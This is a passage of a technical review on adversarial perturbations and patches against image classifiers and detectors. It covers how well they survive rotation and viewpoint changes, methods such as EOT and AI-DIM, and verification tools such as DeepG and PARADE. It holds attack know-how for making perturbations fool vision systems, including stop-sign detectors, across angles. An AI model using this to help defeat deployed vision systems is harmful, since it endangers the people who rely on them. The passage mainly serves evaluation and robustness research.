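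Transfer results differ on upright images, where adding the estimator to DIM slightly lowered success on Inception v4 but raised it from 21.8% to 39.2% on the defended model. Xiang and colleagues argue that survival under rotation is a form of transfer, because the rotation can be treated as part of the target model. This is reasonable, and the estimator improves both for PGD. But for DIM, it greatly improves transfer to the defended model and barely improves survival under rotation on Inception v3, so better transfer doesn't always mean better survival under rotation.

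For most of these attacks, the success rate on unseen models is higher at 30 degrees than at 0. This rate excludes images that the model mislabels after the same rotation without a perturbation, so those errors can't directly explain the rise. More likely, the classifier is less confident on the rotated images it still labels correctly, so a weaker perturbation can change the label. A high success rate on an unseen model at 30 degrees is therefore not good evidence that the perturbation kept its strength.

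EOT is meant to work evenly across angles, and its results on Inception v3 stay between 82.1% and 82.5% at all five tested angles. But 82% is low for an attack with full access to the model and such a large budget, given that plain PGD reaches 100% on the upright image. This may be partly because EOT's search also had to cover shifts and large changes of scale.

The best version, AI-DIM, has a reported advantage over EOT of 35.5 percentage points, averaged over three models and across rotations, shifts and changes of scale. The gain is 16.1 points on Inception v3, whose gradients the attack used, 35.7 on Inception v4 and 54.7 on the defended model. Much of the advantage therefore comes from better transfer between models. The saving in time is clearer. AI-DIM took 566 seconds for 1,000 images and EOT took 56,580, because EOT used 50 samples in each of 50 steps while AI-DIM used ten gradients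 in all.

Another test suggests that the approximation becomes less accurate for larger transformations. The Gaussian kernels give small transformations the most weight. With uniform kernels, which weight all transformations equally, the attack's success rate on Inception v3 fell from 87.5% to 74.6%, even though the test images were themselves heavily transformed (turned by 30 degrees, enlarged by half and shifted by 20 pixels).

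### Starting a query attack from a substitute

An attacker can also build a perturbation on substitute models and then refine it with queries. Xiang and colleagues tested this on upright images with a limit of 10,000 queries. The table shows NES attacks on the defended model and on a defence that resizes and pads every input at random. TI-DIM adds only the blur for shifts to DIM.

| Starting point | Defended model: success | Average queries | Random resizing: success | Average queries |
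|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 95.7% | 1,827 | 8.4% | 4,236 |
| PGD | 97.3% | 1,045 | 65.2% | 895 |
| TI-DIM | 98.9% | 315 | 86.2% | 499 |
| AI-DIM | 99.4% | 183 | 91.7% | 246 |

Starting from AI-DIM cut the queries on the defended model by 90%, though TI-DIM alone accounted for most of that reduction. A good starting point helps because many images then need little or no refinement. Plain NES did badly against random resizing, probably because the attacker can't make both queries in a pair go through the same transformation. A service that rotated its inputs at random would cause the same problem for this kind of attack.

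### Recent transfer attacks

Newer attacks rotate images in more elaborate ways, still mostly to fool unseen models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them during the search. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) combines interpolation with selective rotation and reports higher and less variable success than earlier methods on ImageNet. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports better transfer than the previous best input-transformation attacks.

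Block rotation can greatly improve transfer between models. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* tested it with four blocks and turns of up to 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perturbations made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 94.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% for DIM. On the defended model that was hardest to fool, the rates were 27.4% and 13.7%. These results don't show how the perturbations would perform at other angles, because the test images were upright and turning blocks separately differs from turning the whole picture.

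The same paper shows how easy it is to mistake the effect of the turn itself for transfer. Its main method transposes the finished adversarial image, which amounts to a mirror flip and a quarter turn. In the largest relative gain, transposing raised an attack's success rate on that defended model from 6.2% to 56.0%. But transposed photographs with no perturbation already fooled the model 46.2% of the time, so the perturbation accounts for only about 10 percentage points of the final figure.

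## How far does one perturbation generalise across angles, and at what cost?

A perturbation optimised over randomly drawn angles generally works at the other angles in the same range. Its success rate falls outside that range, sometimes just past the edge. An attacker who widens the range needs a larger perturbation or gets a lower success rate.

"Generalise" can refer to any of three things:

- success at angles inside the optimised range that the search never drew
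- success at angles outside the range
- success at the same angle when other software rotates the image, with a different interpolation method or corner fill.

The main experiments on whole photographs provide little evidence about angles outside the range used for optimisation. Athalye and colleagues tested rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, the same range they had optimised over. Tests of the evolutionary search on the CIFAR-10 frog stopped at 60 degrees, the edge of its range.

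Angles inside the range are easier to check, because the attacker can test the finished δ at new random angles. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gives a bound for how many a test needs. The measured share of successful transformations is within ψ of the true share, with probability at least 1 − φ, if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

For an error of 5 percentage points and a confidence of 95%, n is 738. The formula does not depend on the width of the range, so 738 angles are enough for a 10-degree range or a full turn. However, an error of 5 percentage points corresponds to half a degree in a 10-degree range and 18 degrees in a full turn.

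### Why a wider range needs a larger perturbation

Suppose a classifier responds linearly to δ and the attacker wants to fool it at three orientations of one image. The attack's score at each orientation is the dot product of δ with that orientation's gradient, mapped back to the upright pixel grid. The attack succeeds at an orientation if its score there reaches 1. All three gradients have length 1, and the gradients for the two turned images lie at +60 and −60 degrees to the upright image's gradient.

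These are angles between gradients, not image rotations. Rotating the image by 5 degrees might change the gradient's direction by 60 degrees on a sensitive classifier. If the classifier were exactly rotation-invariant, even a 180-degree rotation would leave the gradient unchanged once it was mapped back to the original orientation.

A perturbation of length 1 along the upright gradient scores 1 on the upright image, which is just enough for the attack to succeed. It scores only 0.5 (the cosine of 60 degrees) at the other two orientations. Doubling its length gives scores of 2, 1 and 1, so the attack succeeds at all three orientations.

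No shorter perturbation can do this. The two outer gradients sum to the upright gradient, so a δ that scores at least 1 on each of them must score at least 2 on the upright image, which requires a length of at least 2.

The cost depends on how far apart the gradients are:

| Angle from the upright gradient to each of the others | Score at the others with length 1 | Length needed for all three |
|---|---|---|
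| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 5.76 |
| 90° | 0 | Impossible |

In the last row, the outer gradients point in opposite directions. Any change that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount, so no budget is large enough. The task can also be impossible when no two gradients are exactly opposed. For example, three gradients spaced 120 degrees apart add up to zero, so the three scores also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

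Adding more orientations does not always cost much more. If K gradients of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, covering them takes a length of √K. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the length needed is √(2K/(K + 1)), which never exceeds 1.42:

| Orientations to cover | Length needed, gradients at right angles | Length needed, cosine similarity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
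| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.41 |

The width of the angle range therefore matters less than how much the gradients at those angles have in common. If they share a large component, the attacker can put most of the perturbation budget into it and use the same pattern for many angles.

A real network is nonlinear, so its gradients change as δ grows. Gradients that conflict at the original image may stop conflicting farther from it, so an attack that is impossible in the linear example may succeed on a real network if the perturbation is large enough.

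Athalye and colleagues observe that broader distributions generally need larger perturbations, which is consistent with the linear example. They also say that EOT can fail because the budget is too small (corresponding to a length below 2 in the three-orientation example) or because the distribution is too large for any perturbation to cover (corresponding to opposed gradients).

Their observation is qualitative, and they do not report how large a perturbation has to be for each range of angles.

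Their experiment on simulated 3D objects gives a rough comparison. They altered the surface patterns of ten computer models, including a turtle and a sofa, and let each object turn to any orientation. Targeted success averaged 83.4%, compared with 96.4% for the photographs, even though the average colour distance was about a hundred times larger. Success also varied more, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points instead of 4.4. However, a 3D object shows different parts of its surface as it turns, and the camera distance and background changed too. The results therefore fit the general observation, but they don't measure how much a wider range of flat rotations lowers success or increases the colour change needed.

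### What a fixed budget buys

The three-orientation example is a special case because the upright image's gradient lies exactly midway between the other two, so covering the turned images doesn't lower the upright image's score. Suppose instead that the attacker cares only about the upright image and one turned image, and that their gradients are 60 degrees apart. If δ has length 1 and points along the upright gradient, the scores are 1 and 0.5, and the attack succeeds only on the upright image. If δ points halfway between the gradients, both scores are 0.87 and the attack fails on both images. Succeeding on both takes a length of 1.15, so an attacker limited to a shorter δ has to choose one.

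Xiang and colleagues' results on Inception v3 show a similar trade-off. With the same budget, EOT did worse than PGD on upright photographs but better on photographs rotated by 30 degrees, although EOT also optimised over shifts and changes of scale.

*Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gives the clearest figures at a fixed budget. A universal perturbation is a single δ that has to work on many different images. The paper applies random transformations to δ and reports how many of them leave it still able to fool the classifier on at least 60% of the test images. For a given dataset, every row uses the same ℓ2 budget.

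| Dataset | Transformations of δ | Standard universal perturbation | Gradient descent on the average | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Rotation up to 5°, scaling, brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 85.4% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | Rotation up to 20° only | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| ImageNet | Rotation up to 10°, shifts, shear, scaling, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |
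| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 2° and shear | 42.7% | 88.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 30°, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 64.1% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10°, shifts, shear, scaling, brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 58.3% | 79.6% |

The second row isolates rotation. The standard perturbation is optimised without rotation, and its score of 0.0% means it can meet the 60% standard only in a very narrow band around upright. Optimising over the range raises the figure to 93.2% without increasing the budget. The CIFAR-10 rows suggest that covering a wider range lowers the figure, since the paper's method falls from 96.1% with rotations of up to 2 degrees to 75.7% with rotations of up to 30. The other transformations also differ between those two rows, but shear and small brightness changes seem unlikely to explain a 20-point drop.

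These tests rotate only δ and add it to an upright image, so they don't test the survival condition directly. An advantage is that the classifier never receives a tilted photograph, which could cause errors even without a perturbation. But the tests also exclude any benefit δ might get from the classifier's tolerance of rotation. If the whole picture turned, the gradient might partly turn with it and stay matched to δ.

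The choice between a targeted and an untargeted attack also affects the range of angles that a fixed budget can cover. In the linear example, if pushing the classifier towards "cat" requires opposite changes at two angles, no perturbation can produce "cat" at both. An untargeted attack could produce "cat" at one angle and "truck" at the other. If the gradients for those two changes are perpendicular and have length 1, a perturbation of length 1.41 is enough. The frog experiment had this kind of result, with four different wrong labels across nine angles. An attacker who needs one particular label therefore usually has to accept a narrower range of angles, a larger perturbation or more failures.

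### Success around a full circle

Most published curves of success against angle are for adversarial patches, not faint perturbations. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) introduced patches that make a classifier give a chosen label in almost any scene. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, so the patch's size limits the attack instead of ε.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, isolated the effect of rotating a patch within the image plane. They optimised patches against ResNet-50 for 15 target labels, drawing angles uniformly from one of four ranges, and tested each patch at angles around the full circle, using 320 new images per angle. They inserted the patches digitally, kept them at a fixed distance from a simulated camera and left the rest of the scene upright. The table shows average targeted success over the full circle for the five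 most effective labels, the middle five and the five least effective.

| Angles used in optimisation | Most effective labels | Middle labels | Least effective labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 8% | 6% | 1% |
| Up to 45° either way | 49% | 35% | 4% |
| Up to 90° either way | 65% | 50% | 2% |
| Full circle | 81% | 49% | 2% |

Patches optimised only at 0 degrees succeeded nearly 100% of the time at that angle for the top and middle labels, but success dropped as soon as the patch turned. A patch that worked perfectly within about 14 degrees of upright and nowhere else would average 8% over the full circle.

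The averages also show that some patches generalise well beyond the range of angles they were optimised for. A range of 45 degrees either way covers a quarter of the circle, so perfect success inside it would add only 25 points to the average. The most effective labels reached 49%, so their success outside the range must have averaged at least 32%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 30% for the patches optimised up to 90 degrees. For the middle labels, the minimum is 13% with the 45-degree range and zero with the 90-degree range, where perfect success inside the range would account for the whole average.

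Widening the range of angles used in optimisation lowered the peak success rate. Middle-label patches optimised over the full circle succeeded between 40% and 80% of the time at every angle, compared with almost 100% at 0 degrees for patches optimised only there. Lennon and colleagues conclude that a wider range improves success in all their experiments, but for rotation, only the most effective labels improved each time the range widened. The middle labels averaged about the same success with a range of 90 degrees either way as with the full circle, and the least effective labels never exceeded 4%. With this patch size, the choice of target label affected success at least as much as the range did.

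The paper gives the spacing between test angles as 60 degrees, but 60 intervals of 6 degrees seems more likely. Its other experiments divide the range into 60 intervals, and it describes several peaks in the rotation curves.

In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, with more target labels, wider rotation ranges also gave lower peaks and higher averages. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, optimised patches for 100 labels, widening the range in steps of 36 degrees, and tested each patch on 512 images over the full circle.

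They suggest that different regions of a patch compete. The most effective pattern for a region may differ between angles, and averaging over angles favours a compromise. This is similar to the conflict between gradients in the linear example, although they did not measure the gradients.

Lennon and colleagues' finding mostly agrees with the earlier one, although they present it as a contrast. A wider range of angles helps an attacker who can't predict the angle, but makes the attack less effective when the angle is predictable.

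Patch size seems to matter a great deal. Fendley and colleagues found that success dropped sharply once the patch was smaller than about 30% of the image's edge length. Neither rotation experiment varied the size, so they don't show how much larger a patch must be to work through a full rotation. The weaker labels might do better with larger patches.

These patch results don't carry over directly to a faint perturbation of a whole photograph. A patch can use strong colours and large shapes, which survive rotation more easily than small changes to existing pixels. But a patch also has to work on hundreds of scenes, rather than the single image an ordinary perturbation is made for.

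For whole images, success rates across a full rotation need to be compared with the models' error rate on unperturbed rotated images. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* rotated CIFAR-10 adversarial examples through 360 degrees, and their success rate on unseen models levelled off at between 70% and 80%. The same four models mislabelled 55% to 62% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images after a transpose. A transpose mirrors the image as well as turning it, so the comparison is not exact, but most of the plateau probably comes from the models' difficulty with turned images rather than from δ. The attacks were also optimised without rotation, so the plateau is not evidence about EOT.

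### Recent tests and changes of viewpoint

Few recent studies test rotation on its own. *Vision Transformers* (2025) optimises patches over rotations of up to 20 degrees in either direction, but also resizes them to between 25% and 125% of their original size, shears them, changes their brightness and contrast, and adds noise. A success rate measured over all these changes together can't show the angle at which rotation alone starts to make the attack fail.

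Aerial images would be a natural test of full 360° rotation, because a vehicle seen from above can point in any direction. However, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) treats the problem as a combination of distance, scale, viewpoint, lighting and weather.

The recent test with the smallest angle steps varies the viewing angle instead. A flat patch looks narrower from the side (foreshortening), whereas rotating an image with R_θ keeps its proportions. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make patches that an object detector mistakes for stop signs. It tested 50 patches for each of 15 text prompts, placing every patch in a digital scene and viewing it from 180 angles in 1-degree steps. For most prompts, the detector's average confidence was highest near the frontal view and fell towards the sides. Adding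 a phrase to the prompt that asked for a sign "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" made the patches less robust.

Their own method optimises a new term for the generator's prompts, using a loss averaged over angles between −90 and 90 degrees. The loss saturates once the detector's confidence passes a threshold. In digital tests, this raised attack effectiveness across viewing angles by 59% relative to the earlier prompts. That is a large gain, but a relative improvement in an average doesn't show how much success still falls at the sides.

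Lennon and colleagues tested the same digital patches under changes of viewpoint. Success dropped to zero by about 70 degrees in almost every case, whether they optimised for the frontal view alone or for views up to 60 degrees to either side. At 70 degrees, a flat patch appears only about a third of its full width, so much of its detail is lost. Because patches rarely worked beyond that angle, average success over a 180-degree span could not go much above 78%. For the most effective labels, this average rose from 34% with the frontal view alone to 52% with the widest range.

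The patches tolerated viewpoint changes better than in-plane rotation, even though they were not trained for viewpoint changes. Their 34% average success rate across viewpoints is equivalent to perfect success over about 61 degrees, compared with 29 degrees for in-plane rotation. When the two were combined, success still peaked at the same in-plane angles, so the two effects seem largely independent.

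A single figure for how far a patch can rotate and still work may also hide large differences between objects. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) reports that a patch designed to suppress object detection works relatively well up to 30 degrees around every axis. But around one axis, the detector's confidence in a cup stayed at zero at 30 degrees, while its confidence in a tennis racket rose from 0.13 to 0.77. At −30 degrees, confidence in the cup also rose, to 0.43, which a test in only the positive direction would have missed.

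### The same angle in different software

An attacker optimises δ with one version of the rotation operator, but the target system may use another. The two versions can produce different pixel values for the same angle.

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, so it keeps the full strength of δ but moves its details by up to about 0.7 pixels. Bilinear interpolation smooths δ, which weakens very fine detail. Perturbations optimised with bilinear interpolation are therefore unlikely to rely on such detail and should usually survive nearest-neighbour rotation. Optimising with nearest-neighbour interpolation could produce fine patterns that bilinear interpolation removes.

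The available evidence on this comes from other kinds of resampling. *IRAD* (2023) resampled images as a defence against AutoAttack. With the same sampling points, bilinear interpolation significantly improved accuracy on attacked images, while nearest-neighbour interpolation made only a marginal difference. This supports the idea that the smoothing matters, but the attacks did not account for resampling when optimising the perturbations.

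*The Scissors Effect* (2026) compared interpolation methods in an attack that randomly resizes the image during the search. When the substitute model was trained normally, switching between bilinear, bicubic and antialiased resizing changed success on other models by less than 2 percentage points. When it was robustly trained, resizing reduced success by 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation and 5.1 points with bicubic, which keeps more fine detail. The interpolation method may therefore matter little in most attacks but a lot in some, though rotation also moves pixels in ways that resizing doesn't.

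*Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) found that bilinear resizing in TensorFlow versions up to 1.13 did not match bilinear resizing in the Python image library PIL. The mismatch lowered the success rate when the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the model, because stopping that early leaves almost no margin for such differences.

Rotating a square image leaves empty corners that cover about 7% of the area at 10 degrees and 17% at 45 degrees, then shrink to nothing at 90 degrees. A black fill leaves these corners without any perturbation, while a mirrored fill puts reflected pieces of both the photograph and δ in them. If the search used a black fill, δ was not optimised for those reflections.

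An attacker who doesn't know the target's software can randomise the interpolation method and fill, along with the angle, at each step. This widens the distribution of transformations, so it may require a larger perturbation. For a fixed angle range, the increase is probably small when the methods produce similar images, because their gradients should then be similar too. To check whether a perturbation depends on particular software, a researcher can repeat the final test with a second image library, which takes less computation.

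## Does a high average success rate mean success at every angle?

A perturbation can have a high average success rate and still fail throughout a narrow range of angles. Even a test with no failures leaves the angles between the tested ones unchecked. A mathematical proof can cover every angle, but so far researchers can produce such proofs only for fairly small networks and images.

### What a sample of angles can rule out

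Suppose a researcher tests a finished perturbation at n random angles and it works at all of them. If it really fails on a share p of the range, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Random angles tested, no failures | Upper bound on the failing share | In a 45° range | In a full turn |
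|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1.33° | 10.6° |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.135° | 1.08° |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.013° | 0.11° |

A failing band of 0.135 degrees is narrow but not implausible. In a 299×299 image, rotating by that much moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 0.35 pixels. A slight zoom that moved them by about 0.3 pixels was enough to restore the correct label of Athalye's tabby cat. The cat's perturbation was an ordinary one, and a perturbation optimised over many angles should be less sensitive, but testing random angles can't rule out a band this narrow.

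Evenly spaced angles are better than random ones at finding a single band of failing angles. If 1,000 of them cover a 45-degree range, they are 0.045 degrees apart, so at least one must fall inside any unbroken failing band wider than that. A thousand random angles would miss a 0.045-degree band 37% of the time. However, testing evenly spaced angles doesn't limit the total share of angles that could fail, because many narrower bands could lie between the tested angles.

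Missed failures matter most for joint success. Suppose every perturbed image fails on 0.1% of the range. True joint success is zero because every image fails somewhere, but a test of 1,000 random angles per image would find no failure for about 37% of the images. Joint success at the tested angles is an upper limit on joint success over the whole range, so adding angles can lower it but not raise it.

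To rule out failures between tested angles, a researcher needs a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change as the image turns. For example, suppose the wrong label scores 2 higher than the correct one at two angles 0.045 degrees apart. The correct label can't overtake it between those angles unless the difference in scores can change by more than about 89 per degree. For a deep network, the limits researchers can prove are usually far above the real rate of change, so this approach rarely helps. Limiting the rate of change works better for the pixel values of the rotated image, which follow a known formula.

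### Enclosing every rotated image

DeepG, a system that Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) describe in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses this approach to prove that a classifier keeps the correct label over a range of rotations. Testing the images one by one would never finish, because bilinear interpolation changes the pixel values continuously and the range contains infinitely many images. DeepG encloses them all instead. For each pixel of the rotated image, it finds one straight line that stays below the pixel's value at every angle in the range and another that stays above it. It finds the lower line in three steps:

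1. Compute the pixel's value at some sampled angles, and find the line that lies as close to these values as possible without rising above any of them.
2. Calculate how far this line could rise above the true value between the samples. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change, and splits the range into smaller pieces until the answer is within a chosen tolerance.
3. Lower the line by that amount plus the tolerance.

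In their example, a handwritten digit turns by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, one pixel has the values 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The first step gives the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which lies at or below all five samples. But the line must be too high at φ = 0, where it gives 1.07, because no pixel value can exceed 1. The second step finds a violation of 0.08 and adds a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the line by 0.10 to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

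A second program, the verifier, carries these bounds through the network layer by layer. It returns a guaranteed minimum for the correct label's lead over every other label. If the minimum is positive, the classifier is correct at every angle in the range. A negative minimum is inconclusive, because the bounds also include images that no rotation produces, and the classifier may be wrong only on those.

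Cutting the range into slices makes the lines fit more closely. Cohen and colleagues ran DeepG on 100 MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. With 6-degree slices, it proved 86 of them robust, in 48 seconds per image. With 1-degree slices, it proved 98 robust, which was every digit the network labelled correctly when upright, but took 211 seconds per image.

### Proving that a whole region fools the classifier

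*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses the same tools for the opposite purpose. Its method, PARADE, proves that a classifier gives one particular wrong label throughout a region of transformations.

In PARADE's rotation experiments, the transformation itself causes the error, with no optimised perturbation. The method finds spatial attacks and proves that every attack within a range works. The results therefore allow a comparison between sampling and proof, but they don't measure how well a perturbation δ survives rotation.

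If an attack combines rotation, scaling and shear, each transformation is a point with three coordinates, and a range for each coordinate gives a box. PARADE works as follows:

1. Try 15,000 random transformations of the image (50,000 if there are four coordinates) and keep those that produce the chosen wrong label.
2. Fit a box around them. The box may also contain transformations that fail.
3. Ask the verifier for a lower bound on the wrong label's lead that holds throughout the box. The bound is a linear function of the coordinates, so it shows in which directions the lead may fall.
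4. If the bound is nowhere negative, the proof is complete.
5. Otherwise, cut away part of the box where the bound is lowest, keeping as much volume as possible, and return to step 3.

The method cuts away only part of what the bound leaves in doubt. If the bound's lowest value is −10, the usual setting shrinks the box until the old bound is at least −6.5 everywhere, then runs the verifier again. The new bound is usually tighter because the box is smaller, so it may show that some of the doubtful part is safe to keep. Cutting more cautiously proves more regions but takes longer. In an experiment with scaling and shifts, the method proved 25 of 46 regions in an average of 264 seconds with the most aggressive setting, and 44 in 871 seconds with the most cautious.

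The table shows all the settings with rotation. Each region belongs to one image and one wrong label.

| Network | Largest rotation either way | Other changes | Regions proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 17° | Scaling, shear | 51 of 54 | 774 s |
| MNIST, small | 13° | Scaling, brightness and contrast | 40 of 48 | 370 s |
| MNIST, large | 10° | Scaling, shear | 44 of 50 | 835 s |
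| MNIST, large | 9° | Scaling, brightness and contrast | 46 of 52 | 537 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 2.5° | Scaling, shear | 29 of 29 | 1,369 s |
| CIFAR-10, small | 8° | Scaling, brightness and contrast | 21 of 25 | 1,481 s |

In total, PARADE proved 231 of 258 regions. A simpler method, which cut each box into more pieces but did not shrink them, proved only 25.

These counts don't show how many degrees of rotation each proved region covers. Dimitrov and colleagues measure a region's size by the number of different images in it, and the median is above 10⁷⁰ in every row of the table. Even a very narrow range of angles can have an enormous count, because a digit's 784 pixels have more than 10²³⁰ possible combinations if each can take just two values.

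### What the average concealed

Dimitrov and colleagues then tested how reliable a sampled success rate is. They adapted EOT to search for the largest box of transformations with an average success rate of at least 90%. On the large MNIST network, with rotation, scaling and shear, this produced 24 boxes with an average success rate of 95.5%.

They then tested the corner of each box nearest to the untransformed image, using a smaller box with sides a tenth as long. The success rate was below 50% in 14 of the 24 corners, including 9 where it was 0%.

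These failures barely affect the average because the corners are small. With three coordinates, a corner takes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the box, or 0.1% of its volume. If the attack fails everywhere in the corner, the average falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test of 1,000 random transformations would include one from the corner on average, and none 37% of the time. The corners are also too small to account for most of the 4.5% of transformations that failed, so the attack must fail in larger regions elsewhere in the boxes.

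Dimitrov and colleagues deliberately chose these corners near the untransformed image, where the rotation and other changes are mildest and the classifier is most likely to be right. The test shows that failures can cluster where an attacker would least want them, but the attack might succeed much more often in a typical corner.

Rotation alone is easier to check, because there is only one coordinate:

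| Coordinates | Share of the box in a corner with sides a tenth as long | Tests needed for 100 values of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 |
| 2 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 4 | 0.01% | 100 million |

If a perturbation fails on a tenth of an angle range, its average success rate can't be above 90%. A rate of 95.5% over 45 degrees means the failing angles add up to about 2 degrees, and a fine sweep can locate them. By contrast, the 96.4% that Athalye and colleagues measured covers five changes at once, so a perturbation could fail over a wide range of angles at one scale and barely lower that figure.

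### Whether newer verifiers reach larger images

The large MNIST network has about 48,000 neurons and takes 28×28 images. The CIFAR-10 network in the rotation tests has fewer than 5,000 neurons. Dimitrov and colleagues say they could not use real-world networks and datasets such as ImageNet with the available verifiers.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since then, mostly in speed. The work below is indirect evidence of what PARADE could now do, because it proves that unperturbed images are classified correctly rather than that perturbed images are misclassified.

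In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) get a closer fit by replacing each straight line with one made of several segments. On a convolutional MNIST network, with rotations of up to 10 degrees and no slicing, this raised the share of images proved robust from 20% to 48%. But each image took an average of 17 minutes, and the tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10.

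The verifier in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* gives up precision for speed. It encloses each pixel's value in a fixed interval and processes many very thin slices on a graphics processor, which made it between 60 and 42,600 times faster than DeepG. It was the first verifier of this kind to go beyond CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64×64 photographs, it proved two networks robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees for 13.1% and 17.4% of the test images. Both networks had been trained to be easier to verify.

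That training can matter more than the size of the image. The same paper tests networks that choose a steering angle from 66×200 driving images rotated by up to 2 degrees. With ordinary training, the guaranteed range of steering angles was 180 degrees wide, which covers every possible answer. With the special training, it was 5.43 degrees wide.

Super-DeepG, the latest successor to DeepG, combines much of this speed with DeepG's precision. Cohen and colleagues replaced DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. The time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40 seconds for the 98 MNIST digits, and from 40 minutes to under 8 seconds for CIFAR-10 images with rotations of up to 10 degrees. Both methods proved robustness for 65% of the CIFAR-10 images. On a Tiny ImageNet network without special training, Super-DeepG proved robustness to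 rotations of up to 5 degrees for 18 of 100 images, taking 3.73 seconds per image.

Other recent work covers more kinds of transformation rather than larger images. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of Batten and colleagues to flat surfaces, such as road signs, that a camera views from different positions.

The limit has moved from 32×32 images to somewhat larger ones, but success is low on networks without special training. Super-DeepG looks like a natural replacement for DeepG inside PARADE because its bounds also show how each pixel changes with the angle. PARADE needs that information to choose where to cut, and fixed intervals don't provide it.

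The same tools could also check a perturbation of the kind EOT produces. The perturbed image x + δ is still an image, so a researcher could use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier outputs the target label at every angle. None of these papers reports doing this. It is probably still infeasible for the photographs in the main EOT experiments, because Inception v3 takes images with about 22 times as many pixel values as Tiny ImageNet.

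A verifier is unnecessary when the number of transformed images is finite because, as Balunović and colleagues point out, brute force is enough. Nearest-neighbour rotation produces a finite number of images, since each output pixel switches from one original pixel to another only at certain angles. By a rough count, a 32×32 image takes about 3,000 different forms over a 45-degree range. Testing one angle between each pair of consecutive switches would show exactly whether the attack succeeds at every angle in that range. A 224×224 image takes about a million forms, which is slow to test but possible for a few images.

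### How to test a perturbation for rotation

In most cases, then, a researcher has to rely on sampling. A careful test of one perturbed image would go as follows:

1. **State the rotation operator.** Give the software, the interpolation method and the fill for the empty corners, and turn the upright image once for each angle. A proof, too, covers only the operator it assumes.
2. **Sweep the unperturbed image.** Record the angles at which the classifier already gives a wrong label (or, for a targeted attack, the target label), to serve as the baseline.
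3. **Sweep the perturbed image in even steps.** Include both ends of the range, where δ had help from neighbouring angles on only one side during the search.
4. **Look for the worst angle.** Record the wrong label's lead at each step, not just the label. Then repeat the sweep with steps a tenth as large around the lowest points, where a hidden failure is most likely.
5. **Test held-out angles.** After the optimisation has finished, draw 1,000 new random angles and report the failures with the upper bound they imply. If the search used a fixed list of angles, test the midpoints between them as well.
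6. **Report more than the average.** Give the lowest lead, the widest unbroken range of failures and the number of angles tested. Over a set of images, add success at the worst angle and joint success, each with its unperturbed baseline.

The right step size depends on the image. A reasonable rule of thumb is to move the pixels at the middle of each edge by no more than a tenth of a pixel, about a third of the movement that restored the tabby cat's label:

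| Image size | Step | Angles for a 45° range | Angles for a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 0.36° | 126 | 1,005 |
| 224×224 | 0.051° | 880 | 7,037 |
| 299×299 | 0.038° | 1,174 | 9,393 |

Following this rule takes little computation compared with the attack, because a test needs only forward passes through the network. For the 90-degree range in Athalye's demonstration, the rule would require about 2,350 angles instead of his 301, still fewer than the 3,000 rotated images the attack processed.

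## Do these perturbations survive printing and a moving camera?

Some perturbations survive both if the attacker optimises them over many simulated views. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Printed patterns also fool newer detectors from many angles, but they often work less well when the camera is far away or at a steep angle to the pattern. Most of these patterns are plainly visible, so the results are only a rough guide to fainter perturbations.

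### What changes when the camera moves

Moving a camera around an object usually changes the object's size and proportions in the picture, whereas a flat rotation does not. A flat sign looks narrower from the side, and its nearer edge looks taller than its farther one. If a sign 30 cm wide is turned 45 degrees away from the camera, the nearer edge looks 54% taller from half a metre but only 4% taller from 5 metres.

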